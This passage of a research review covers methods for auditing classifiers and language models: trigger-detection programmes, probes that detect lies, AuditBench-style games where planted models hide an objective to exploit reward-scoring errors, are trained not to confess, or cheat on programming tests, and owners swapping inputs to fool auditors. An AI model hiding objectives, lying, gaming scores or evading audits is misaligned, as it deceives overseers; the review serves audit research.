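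The researchers then used nine methods that need no images of the trigger. Most of these generate pictures that push the model towards a chosen answer. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

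The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

Casper and colleagues made pictures of the ten inner neurons that most increased the logit of the class linked to each trigger. These pictures helped people less than pictures made from the logit itself. The researchers suggest that the model detects a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons also show many irrelevant features.

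Even a hit rate of 49% is probably higher than an auditor would achieve with the same tools. The researchers aimed each method at the class that the trigger produced, and the right trigger was always among the eight options. An auditor of the same classifier would have 1,000 classes to search and no list of options. The researchers also warn that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find. Because every question concerned a real trigger, the study does not show how often the methods would raise false alarms on sound models.

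A competition the following year removed the list of options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes five attempts to name four more triggers, all ordinary objects, in the same network. Entrants knew which class each trigger produced, such as "lawn mower", but not what the trigger was.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
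| SNAFUE | Right | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | Right | "Basket" | Right | Right |
| TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries were right 15 times out of 20, which is impressive given that three of the four triggers worked on less than a third of images. RFLA-Gen2 also beat all previous results on the original 12 triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

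The two entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs uses CLIP to turn words into directions in the classifier's activation space, then ranks the words by how much more the target class responds to them in the faulty network than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. RFLA-Gen2 looks for differences between the two networks' predictions. Prototype Generation and FEUD found three triggers each without relying on a clean network. Clean ImageNet classifiers are easy to download, but an auditor of a private medical classifier usually has no clean version and can't train one without the data.

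### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of tests with planted faults comes from TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations often use models from outside suppliers and can't see the training data.

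In each detection round, teams submitted programs that gave the probability that a model contained a trigger, and the organisers ran them on a hidden collection of clean and faulty models. Unlike the competition to name triggers, this design measured false alarms as well as hits. The organisers came to rely on AUROC and a measure of how accurate the probabilities were.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the inspector has a collection of similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion starts from a wrong output and searches for an input pattern that produces it. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew.

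Teams could train their detectors on models that the organisers had labelled clean or faulty. Many detectors overfitted to those models. They still worked well when the network design changed, but were very sensitive to how long a model had trained, its learning rate and the type of trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

An outside auditor usually has one classifier and no labelled collection of similar ones. TrojAI therefore also tested methods that work with little data or a single model. One of the most successful methods trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then looked for statistical differences between the students and the original. Most teams adapted their methods to these conditions, but TrojAI's report calls the problem theoretically very challenging.

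False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble planted triggers. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. Detecting such a weakness is a false alarm if the auditor claims that someone tampered with the model, but may be correct if the auditor claims only that a certain pattern makes the model fail.

TrojAI also tested whether detectors could find weaker triggers in language models. In one set of question-answering models, weakening the triggers lowered the detectors' AUROC by a median of less than 0.05. The results were worse for a set of large language models. The four best detectors had all scored 1.0 on the original models, but the worst of the four was roughly at chance on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a detector with a perfect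 score on strong planted faults may do worse on weaker ones.

Methods that read activations had mixed results in the programme. Linear probes detected triggered behaviour in language models, often best in the early and middle layers, but their performance depended on how the trigger was trained in. Sparse autoencoders had difficulty isolating a particular trigger's features without labelled examples, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have.

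### A cough that improved the score

A shortcut can make a classifier look better. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a collection of emotional speech. Training a classifier on the altered recordings raised its AUROC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. An auditor who tested it only on recordings with the same coughs would conclude it was the better model.

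To find out which part of a recording a classifier relies on, the researchers use a method that needs only black-box access. They silence random stretches of the recording or replace them with noise, and record the classifier's score for about 3,000 altered versions. They then fit a simpler model that predicts the score based on which stretches were altered.

The first experiment tested the method on sounds whose position in the recording was known. For a classifier that detects the word "little", the method almost perfectly ranked the parts of the recording that contained the word above the others. Results for music, speech, dogs and drums were lower but well above chance. A second experiment used the cough classifier to illustrate how the method can expose a shortcut. It compared explanations of the same recording for models trained with and without the added coughs. An auditor still needs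 a recording that contains a cough to expose the shortcut this way.

The known positions also showed that an explanation can pass a common check and still point to the wrong place. When auditors don't know what a model relies on, they can remove the parts that an explanation rates as most important and measure how far the score falls. In the drum task, this check ranked a method called SHAP first, but SHAP came last when the methods were compared against the true positions of the drum hits.

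### An agent that proposes its own suspects

Another approach is to have a program think of possible features and test them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built such a program, called SAIA, around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that much stronger ones have since replaced. SAIA uses the classifier's scores but not its activations. It works as follows:

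1. Propose features that might affect the score for an object, such as the background.
2. Generate or edit images to test each one, and settle on a description.
3. Generate new images that should score high or low if the description is right.
4. If the scores don't fit, revise the description and start again, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models. Each combined an ordinary object detector with a rule that lowered the score when a chosen feature was missing, such as a beach behind a bird. The researchers told SAIA the object but not the feature. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better with each round of revision. When a model relied strongly on the feature, another language model judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth than those of three rival methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

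A further ten models relied on two features each. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that responded only when both were present, but in only one of the five that responded to either. The researchers think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one feature that works. If a melanoma classifier responded to either ink or a ruler, an auditor who stopped after finding ink would miss the ruler.

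Every model in these tests had a planted feature, so the results don't show how often SAIA would report a reliance in a sound model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SAIA depends on the quality of the generated images and that the language model's assumptions limit what it tests. SAIA did worse on models with unusual biases, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men in aprons.

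### When almost every example fits the shortcut

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts when there were few images and the shortcut almost always appeared with the same class. For a skin classifier, for example, almost every inked lesion in the data would be a melanoma.

Most of the correction methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. The researchers tested these methods once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps so that a person can spot different strategies. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal in size. Because few images broke the pattern, it was also hard to tell which corrected model was best.

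An outside auditor has the same problem if the reference set contains few inked moles. The auditor could make more by adding ink to pictures of ordinary moles, but would think to do this only if they already suspected that ink affects the classifier.

The most consistent correction method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. The same researchers had helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The method retrains the classifier, but its first step could help an auditor detect faults. That step changes an image slightly so that the classifier's answer flips, and an expert then judges whether the change affected the feature that ought to matter.

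If the classifier's answer changes from "benign" to "melanoma" because the generator added purple ink marks beside the mole, a dermatologist would reject the change as irrelevant. The share of changes that the expert accepts is a rough measure of whether the classifier uses valid features. The method can expose reliance on ink even if nobody suspected it beforehand, provided the generator can draw ink. Bender and colleagues argue that this approach can also reveal faults that heatmaps miss, such as reliance on an object's size or on the absence of a feature.

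### From a group of errors to a correct description

Slice-discovery methods such as Domino give the auditor groups of images on which the classifier does badly. A person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images produced by two such methods and asked them to suggest where an object-detection model fails. The groups helped somewhat more than a simple baseline did, but people still found it difficult to form a correct hypothesis. The study was small, so it is better evidence that this problem exists than of how common it is.

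### Confirming a fault and discovering one

The studies gave their inspectors different amounts of help, and several did not test sound models.

| Study | Fault | What the inspector had | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV | Tag, stripes or blur | The right concept to test | Tag and stripes, but not blur | None found |
| Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV | Tag, stripes or blur | Other concepts only | None | None found |
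| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | 12 triggers | Target class and eight options | 49% for the best single method | No sound models tested |
| Casper and colleagues, 2024 | Four triggers | Target class; some entries also used a clean model | 15 of 20 guesses | No sound models tested |
| Reese and colleagues | Triggers in language models | Labelled models to learn from | AUROC of 1.0 for the four best detectors, but near chance for one on weaker triggers | Included in the AUROC |
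| Li and colleagues | Two features per model | The object's name | Both features in 4 of 5 models that needed both, and in 1 of 5 that needed either | No sound models tested |

The difference is clearest with TCAV, which succeeded or failed on the same models depending on whether the researchers tested for the right concept. Discovery worked better in experiments that narrowed the search by providing the target class or a clean model for comparison.

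An auditor can therefore trust a test for a named shortcut more than a general search that finds nothing. An audit report should list the features the auditor tested, since a clean result for ink and rulers is no evidence about hospital tags.

### Predicting which single inputs a classifier gets wrong

Researchers have also tried to predict individual mistakes without describing what causes them. The usual baseline is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. Computing confidence requires only the outputs, so a score based on activations is useful only if using it predicts mistakes better than confidence alone.

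*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared the two on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, averaged over 77 sets of distorted or unusual images.

| Score | Needed besides the classifier | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Nothing | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | Nothing | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
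| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance of training activations | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to nearest training images | Training activations | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| TrustScore, based on neighbours in each class | Training activations and labels | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Canary, combined with confidence | Training activations and labels; labelled validation images | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

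No activation score beat confidence when used alone. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. Shin and Kim explain that most such scores measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which confidence already reflects.

Canary takes the activations just before the output layer and removes the 512 directions in which they vary most. It then measures the distance from what is left to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It combines this distance with confidence, using a weight chosen on labelled validation images.

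The gains were consistent but small. Across five classifiers, Canary matched or beat confidence in 379 of 385 tests, and its worst loss was 0.0002. Its average gain for ViT-B/16 was 0.0008, which means it correctly ordered eight more of every 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer than confidence did. It reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs by about 0.5% for ViT-B/16 and 5% for EfficientNet-B4. The gains were generally largest where confidence performed worst.

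An outside auditor would have to replace the training images with a reference set. Since Canary uses the 100th nearest neighbour, the set would need at least 100 correctly classified images per class, or 100,000 for ImageNet. A two-class melanoma classifier would need far fewer, but the distances would then depend on which images the auditor collected.

Canary also misses errors in which an image looks typical of the wrong class. A shortcut could cause such errors. If most melanomas in the training set had ink beside them, an inked mole might produce activations typical of a melanoma, with high confidence and a short distance to the training images.

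#### A much larger gain that does not hold up

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) reports a far bigger advantage for activations. A separate network trained to predict the errors of a ResNet-50 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for confidence.

The average comes from three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one did no better than chance. The reported ±25.3 is the standard deviation of these scores. The usual 95% confidence interval for their mean extends from 16% to above 100%, so these three runs can't show that the method beats chance on average.

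The study's proposed explanation, spectral drift, is also weak. Spectral drift is a change in the frequency patterns of activations from one layer to the next. It averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a reported effect size of 0.16 standard deviations. If drift is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that effect size gives an AUROC of Φ(0.16/√2), or about 0.55. In the run that scored 90.9%, removing the part of the predictor that measures these frequencies raised the score to 95.8%.

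Two problems make even the good runs hard to interpret. The study trained and scored the predictor on errors in the validation set, without describing any separation between the errors used for each. At 94% accuracy, 10,000 images contain only about 600 errors, which a network with 1.3 million parameters might memorise. The near-chance score for confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also suggests a mistake in the comparison, because confidence reached an AUROC of about 0.79 in Shin and Kim's tests on distorted images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

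The study's method requires many labelled errors but not the original training images. Until someone repeats the study with separate images for training and testing, it is not good evidence that activations predict errors better than confidence does.

#### Comparing inputs with trusted examples

EleutherAI, a research group, tested whether activations can reveal that a model has switched to a different way of answering. It trained language models from 2023 and 2024 to answer correctly when a question mentioned one set of names and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned another. The researchers measured how far the activations for each new question were from those for a trusted set of normal questions.

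The Mahalanobis distance separated the two kinds of answer with an average AUROC of 0.87. A method that also used statistics from the whole batch of unlabelled test questions reached 0.94. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks but unreliable on a few.

A smaller experiment used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool an image classifier. The AUROC was about 0.8, depending on the layer, but detection was no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such changes.

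These methods need trusted examples rather than the original training set, so an outside auditor could try them with reference images that the classifier gets right. But the classifier can get an image right for an invalid reason. If the trusted set includes melanomas that the classifier recognised by their ink, these methods will treat reliance on ink as normal.

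## Experiments that vary how much the auditor can see

Owners often resist letting outsiders look inside their models. Two papers from 2024 take opposing positions on how much access an audit needs, and a study from November 2026 tested this on small classifiers and language models.

### The case for each level of access

In their paper on audit access, Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can submit only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. This makes it hard to find failures that typical test sets miss, such as planted triggers. An owner who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

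White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to know how each of the 150,528 numbers in a small photograph affects the melanoma logit. With the scores alone, the auditor could change the numbers one at a time, which would take 150,529 queries. With the weights, the auditor can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass.

Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no probe can predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably can't tailor its answers to that claim. Test conversations can only show that it didn't tailor its answers in those conversations. Similarly, if no probe can detect ink from a melanoma classifier's activations, the classifier probably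 can't be relying on ink. However, a probe may also fail because it is too simple or was trained on too few examples.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access because it gives evidence about the model people will actually use. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the network's design and the training settings, so an auditor who finds few images of dark skin in the data still has to test the classifier, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car. A black-box test also reveals fewer secrets, requires less technical skill and still works if the owner switches to a different network design.

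For some audits, the auditor may need only the model's outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for disparate impact, such as differences in selection rates between groups. An auditor can estimate these rates by sampling.

Both papers want auditors to be able to at least submit queries, since white-box access includes that ability. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more, and Casper and colleagues accept that white-box access doesn't guarantee rigour. They disagree mainly about how much an auditor gains by looking inside the model, and the answer may vary from one audit to another.

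Cen and Alur's argument also depends on the owner's honesty. They describe black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the owner returns the answers that the model in use gave to the auditor's inputs.

### Varying access, queries and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each resource helps. They replaced the human auditor with a neural network that produces a finding from whatever the auditor can see. They call this network a probe, although it sees only outputs at the lowest level of access.

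They varied three things:

- **Access.** The probe sees the model's answer, then also the logit or word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Queries.** The auditor has more or fewer inputs with the model's responses to them.
- **Computing.** The probe has more or fewer adjustable parameters.

At each new level of access, the researchers froze the probe from the previous level and added a block of neurons to read the newly visible layer. They trained 64 probes for every combination of resources, using eight random starting points for each of eight versions of the data.

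In two of the three tasks, the audited models were small classifiers with five numerical inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. Goyal and colleagues trained each classifier on its own artificial dataset and drew the auditor's queries from a separate distribution, so the probe had to work without the classifier's training data, as it would in an outside audit.

### Measuring a gap between groups

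One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of members who receive a positive prediction. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

Access to the inner layers reduced the estimate's average error by only 0.01–0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04–0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02–0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave fairly accurate estimates.

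Inner layers add little here because the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs. The main difficulty is estimating two averages from a limited number of queries. An auditor could do this without a probe by subtracting one group's share of positive predictions from the other's. If both shares are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√n for n queries, which is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000.

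The benefit of a larger probe is partly an artefact of the design. The probe receives the queries and the distance between every pair of them, which is 5,450 numbers for 100 queries, so the smallest probes had just one neuron in each hidden layer to stay near their parameter limits.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and owners could bargain over resources. In a fairness audit, for example, an owner who refuses to reveal activations might offer more queries instead. The same trade could work for comparing a melanoma classifier's error rates on light and dark skin, but the auditor would also need a correct diagnosis for every image.

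### Catching an answer that belongs to another input

Another task was to detect when the owner of a classifier secretly swaps the auditor's input for a different one. For example, an owner who wants to hide how the classifier responds to inked moles might wait for the auditor to submit an image of one, run a similar image of a clean mole instead, and return that result.

The researchers made the substitutions hard to spot. For each query, they looked for inputs that the classifier put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, then chose the one most similar to the query. The probe had to distinguish the substituted responses from honest ones, on classifiers and queries that were not in its training data.

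With only predictions as input, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or how many queries it was trained on. "Benign" could be the classifier's actual output for almost any image, so an auditor can't tell that the label is false without already knowing how the classifier would respond.

Each further level of access changed the average AUROC as follows:

| Newly visible | Change in AUROC |
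|---|---|
| Logit | +0.08 |
| Last hidden layer | +0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| First hidden layer | +0.05 |

These gains bring the average to about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than chance at any level of access. Results improved up to about 100 queries per classifier and then levelled off, and larger probes rarely helped.

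The first hidden layer probably helps because the classifier computes it directly from the input. It can preserve details that later layers discard, and these details won't match the query if the owner ran the classifier on a different input.

The value of access also depends on how careful the owner is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers did not match the confidence of the two inputs. The substitutes then tended to have logits close to zero, and the logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined owner might also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an output, but they tested only substitutes that were genuine responses to a different input.

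An auditor with the weights can do a much simpler test by running the query and comparing the results. The experiment is therefore most relevant to auditors who receive activations from the owner but not the weights.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive the user. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and classified whether the reply was a lie. This table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes.

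| The probe sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. Access to one hidden layer with 100 conversations gave better results than access to no hidden layers with 3,000. Activations can carry information showing that the model represents the correct answer, which the text of a false reply often does little to reveal.

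The amount of data needed to make up for less access differed by model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 conversations without access to any hidden layers gave better results than 100 conversations with access to one. Extra computing made little difference for any of the models. With 3,000 conversations, logistic regression, which has no hidden layers of its own, matched the best neural probes in almost every case.

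These results did not carry over to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on models that denied knowing an answer, picked a wrong option when a user stated a harmful purpose, or described their own character falsely. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models picked wrong options, it was no better than chance, at 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

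More training examples made this problem slightly worse for probes with access to hidden layers. When the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 conversations, their average AUROC on new kinds of lie fell by 0.015–0.028, while it rose for probes without this access.

A likely explanation is that the probes learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The probes were not given its text, but the model had processed it before replying, so it affected the activations. On Llama, the probes lost the least accuracy on false self-descriptions, the only new kind of lie that could also involve an instruction to lie.

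An auditor of a medical classifier could make a similar mistake. A probe trained to flag errors caused by ink might do very well on new inked images but miss errors caused by rulers. To find out, the auditor would have to test the probe on a kind of error left out of its training. The experiment also shows that greater access can make this problem harder to notice, because it improves performance on the familiar kind of error.

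### How far the results apply

The audited classifiers have only 865 weights and constants each, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50. They take five input numbers instead of 150,528, and they learned labels generated by other random networks. The study can't show which layers of a medical image classifier would be most useful.

Like the detectors in the TrojAI programme, the probes relied on information that an outside auditor normally lacks. They were trained on 1,155 classifiers with known fairness gaps and about 1,050 with known substitutions, all with the same design as the test classifiers.

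Two features of the design may distort the measured gains from access. The plots of the fairness results show the best of 64 probes, chosen by test score, so a typical probe would make larger errors. Probes with more access also have more parameters, because each added layer requires its own block. The extra parameters probably explain little of the benefit of access in the other two tasks, since larger probes rarely helped there.

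More importantly, the study gave its auditors no access beyond activations. They couldn't compute gradients, alter activations, inspect weights or choose each query based on earlier answers, so the study didn't test many of the techniques that Casper and colleagues consider the main advantages of white-box access. The probes also always targeted something specified in advance. Searching for an unknown shortcut is a different problem, and the closest experiments on how an auditor's access affects that search involve language models.

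### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and challenge investigators to identify it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured chocolate.

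Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four human teams in this game found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team with only black-box access did not find it, while a team with the weights and training data did. This comparison can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, and four teams are too few to show how much of the difference was due to skill or luck.

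In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues returned to the same hidden objective with an AI agent as the auditor. They write that success in earlier audits relied crucially on the training data. Their method trains two copies of the audited model, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

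With these descriptions, the agent could find the hidden objective without the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions sometimes contained false details, so the researchers looked for repeated themes and checked them with other methods. Descriptions from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring errors, but those from two-thirds of the way through did not.

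Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the documents about scoring errors almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from all the stages did worse, because they tended to search the later data, where they thought the fault had originated.

AuditBench compares tools on a larger scale, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. The models were also trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. That tool is black-box, but it needs an interface that lets the model continue raw text, and an owner may not offer one.

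Tools that used activations were less successful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the evidence. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study couldn't measure a false-alarm rate.

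The most successful tools in these games can't be applied directly to a melanoma classifier, which returns only labels or scores. Having the model continue a passage works because a language model can reproduce the kind of text it learned from, and the two copies in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method can already process and generate text. The hidden objective was also unusually easy to put into words, because the model had learned about the scoring errors from documents that described them. A classifier that relies on ink may have activations that respond to ink, but its training included no descriptions of that fault.

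The design of the games is easier to transfer. Experiments that plant shortcuts and triggers in classifiers already resemble it, but an AI agent could repeat the same audit many times with each tool. AuditBench also gives a reason to test the tool and its user together, since a neuron label that correctly points to purple marks is of little use if the auditor doesn't think to test for ink.

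## Audits of classifiers already released

Without a planted fault to check against, an auditor of a released classifier can change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes, or repair the suspected part and count the remaining errors. A researcher who audited two public audio deepfake detectors in August 2026 did both, and reversed some early conclusions during the audit.

### Two audio deepfake detectors

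AASIST and SSL-AASIST each classify a clip of about four seconds of speech as genuine or fake. Organisations that use such detectors often send low-confidence cases to a person, which works only if the detector's confidence is low when it is wrong.

The weights of both detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, are public, so the researcher had white-box access. Both condense a clip into 160 activations, called the embedding, and a linear output layer turns these into a score. They also produce the embedding with the same network design, which has one branch for frequency and one for time. They differ mainly in how they process the raw sound. AASIST starts with 70 fixed frequency filters and has about 298,000 parameters, while SSL-AASIST starts with a large speech model, XLS-R, and has about 318 million.

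The developers trained both classifiers on ASVspoof 2019, a public corpus of genuine and fake speech. The researcher tested them on that corpus and on a newer one, ASVspoof 5.

#### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar speech

On ASVspoof 2019, the AASIST detector's own confidence predicted its ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.954, while the best internal signal reached 0.659. The researcher had expected the activations to reveal mistakes better than confidence did. Shin and Kim found a similar result when they compared image classifiers.

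On ASVspoof 5, both detectors failed, mostly by calling genuine clips fake. AASIST misclassified 702 genuine clips and 64 fakes. SSL-AASIST misclassified 576 genuine clips and no fakes. (The reported rates imply 1,000 clips of each kind.) Across all the clips, confidence still seemed to predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.656 for AASIST and 0.866 for SSL-AASIST.

These figures are misleading because nearly all the errors fall in one class. SSL-AASIST classified 1,424 clips correctly, of which 424 were genuine and 1,000 fake. Among genuine clips alone, its confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.582. The overall AUROC of 0.866 is an average over all pairs of errors and correct answers, so the AUROC for wrongly rejected genuine clips against correctly rejected fakes must be about 0.99. Confidence therefore mostly separated genuine speech from fakes, which is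 the detector's ordinary task, and did little to identify its mistakes.

For AASIST, the AUROC among genuine clips was 0.339, worse than chance. The detector was usually more confident about genuine clips it wrongly rejected than about those it accepted. Sending only uncertain clips to a person would have caught almost none of these errors. On ASVspoof 2019, the same calculation within the class that contained nearly all the errors gave 0.893, so the change of corpus made confidence unreliable.

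#### Locating the fault

A high error rate on new speech can have at least three causes. The threshold may be in the wrong place, the output layer may give the wrong weights to the 160 activations, or the embedding may no longer distinguish genuine speech from fakes. The researcher fitted a probe to the embedding to test for the third cause, then tried two simple repairs. The first moved only the threshold, and the second refitted only the output layer. The researcher chose each repair using one part of the data and measured the errors on another.

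| | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the embedding, ASVspoof 2019 (AUROC) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Probe on the embedding, ASVspoof 5 (AUROC) | 0.859 | 0.996 |
| Error rate on ASVspoof 5, as released | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| After moving the threshold | 28.9% (23% of errors removed) | 4.2% (85% removed) |
| After refitting the output layer | 23.0% (39% removed) | 3.0% (90% removed) |

SSL-AASIST still ranked the clips well. Its estimated probabilities that a clip was genuine had fallen towards zero for both classes, but lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.0003 separated them again. AASIST's scores for the two classes overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

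AASIST lost some information at each step. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.881 on the frequency branch and 0.859 on the embedding, while the detector's own score reached 0.776. An auditor's advice would depend on which layer they probed. Based on the frequency branch, a low-effort repair could remove 48% of the errors, but the output layer receives only the embedding, and the refit on the embedding removed 39%.

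The scores alone would have shown much of this. The usual measure in this field is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often. On ASVspoof 5 it was 4.2% for SSL-AASIST and 29.6% for AASIST, which shows that only AASIST needed more than a new threshold. The activations also showed that some of AASIST's remaining errors came from an outdated output layer and most of the rest from the embedding. The researcher did not retrain AASIST, so it is unknown how much that would help.

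The comparison may also flatter SSL-AASIST. XLS-R learned from 436,000 hours of recordings, including the collection from which ASVspoof 5 takes its genuine speech.

#### Two directions at one layer

The researcher next tested which directions in activation space change AASIST's classification, using a layer in the frequency branch and clips from ASVspoof 2019. The class-mean direction, which is the difference between the two classes' mean activations, pointed from genuine clips towards fakes. Adding it to a genuine clip's activations lowered the estimated probability that the clip was genuine from 0.997 to 0.015. Subtracting it from a fake clip's activations raised that probability from 0.107 to 0.885. Random directions of the same length barely changed either probability.

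A probe on the same layer distinguished the classes almost perfectly, but steps along its direction barely changed the detector's output. In a test with steps of equal length, the class-mean direction lowered a genuine clip's probability to 0.033, while the probe's direction left it at 0.997 and a random direction left it at 0.999. This is the effect expected from the example with two correlated activations, observed here in a working detector.

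Measuring the angle between the two directions would not have revealed the problem. Their cosine similarity was 0.391, well above the average of about 0.09 for random directions, so an auditor might have assumed that the detector responds to both.

The contrast was weaker at other layers. At two more layers of AASIST and one of SSL-AASIST, moving along the probe's direction did flip the verdict on genuine clips, but only with steps 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as those required along the class-mean direction. At SSL-AASIST's embedding, random directions also flipped the verdict, so the test was useless there.

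#### Findings that did not carry over

The researcher investigated nine questions in both detectors. Three answers were the same, one was the same only under some conditions, three were opposite, and two questions made no sense for the second detector.

Three findings carried over. Confidence predicted errors on familiar speech. Changing the activations along some direction could flip the verdict. After a small, deliberate change to the sound made a detector accept a fake, its inner layers still contained evidence of the fake.

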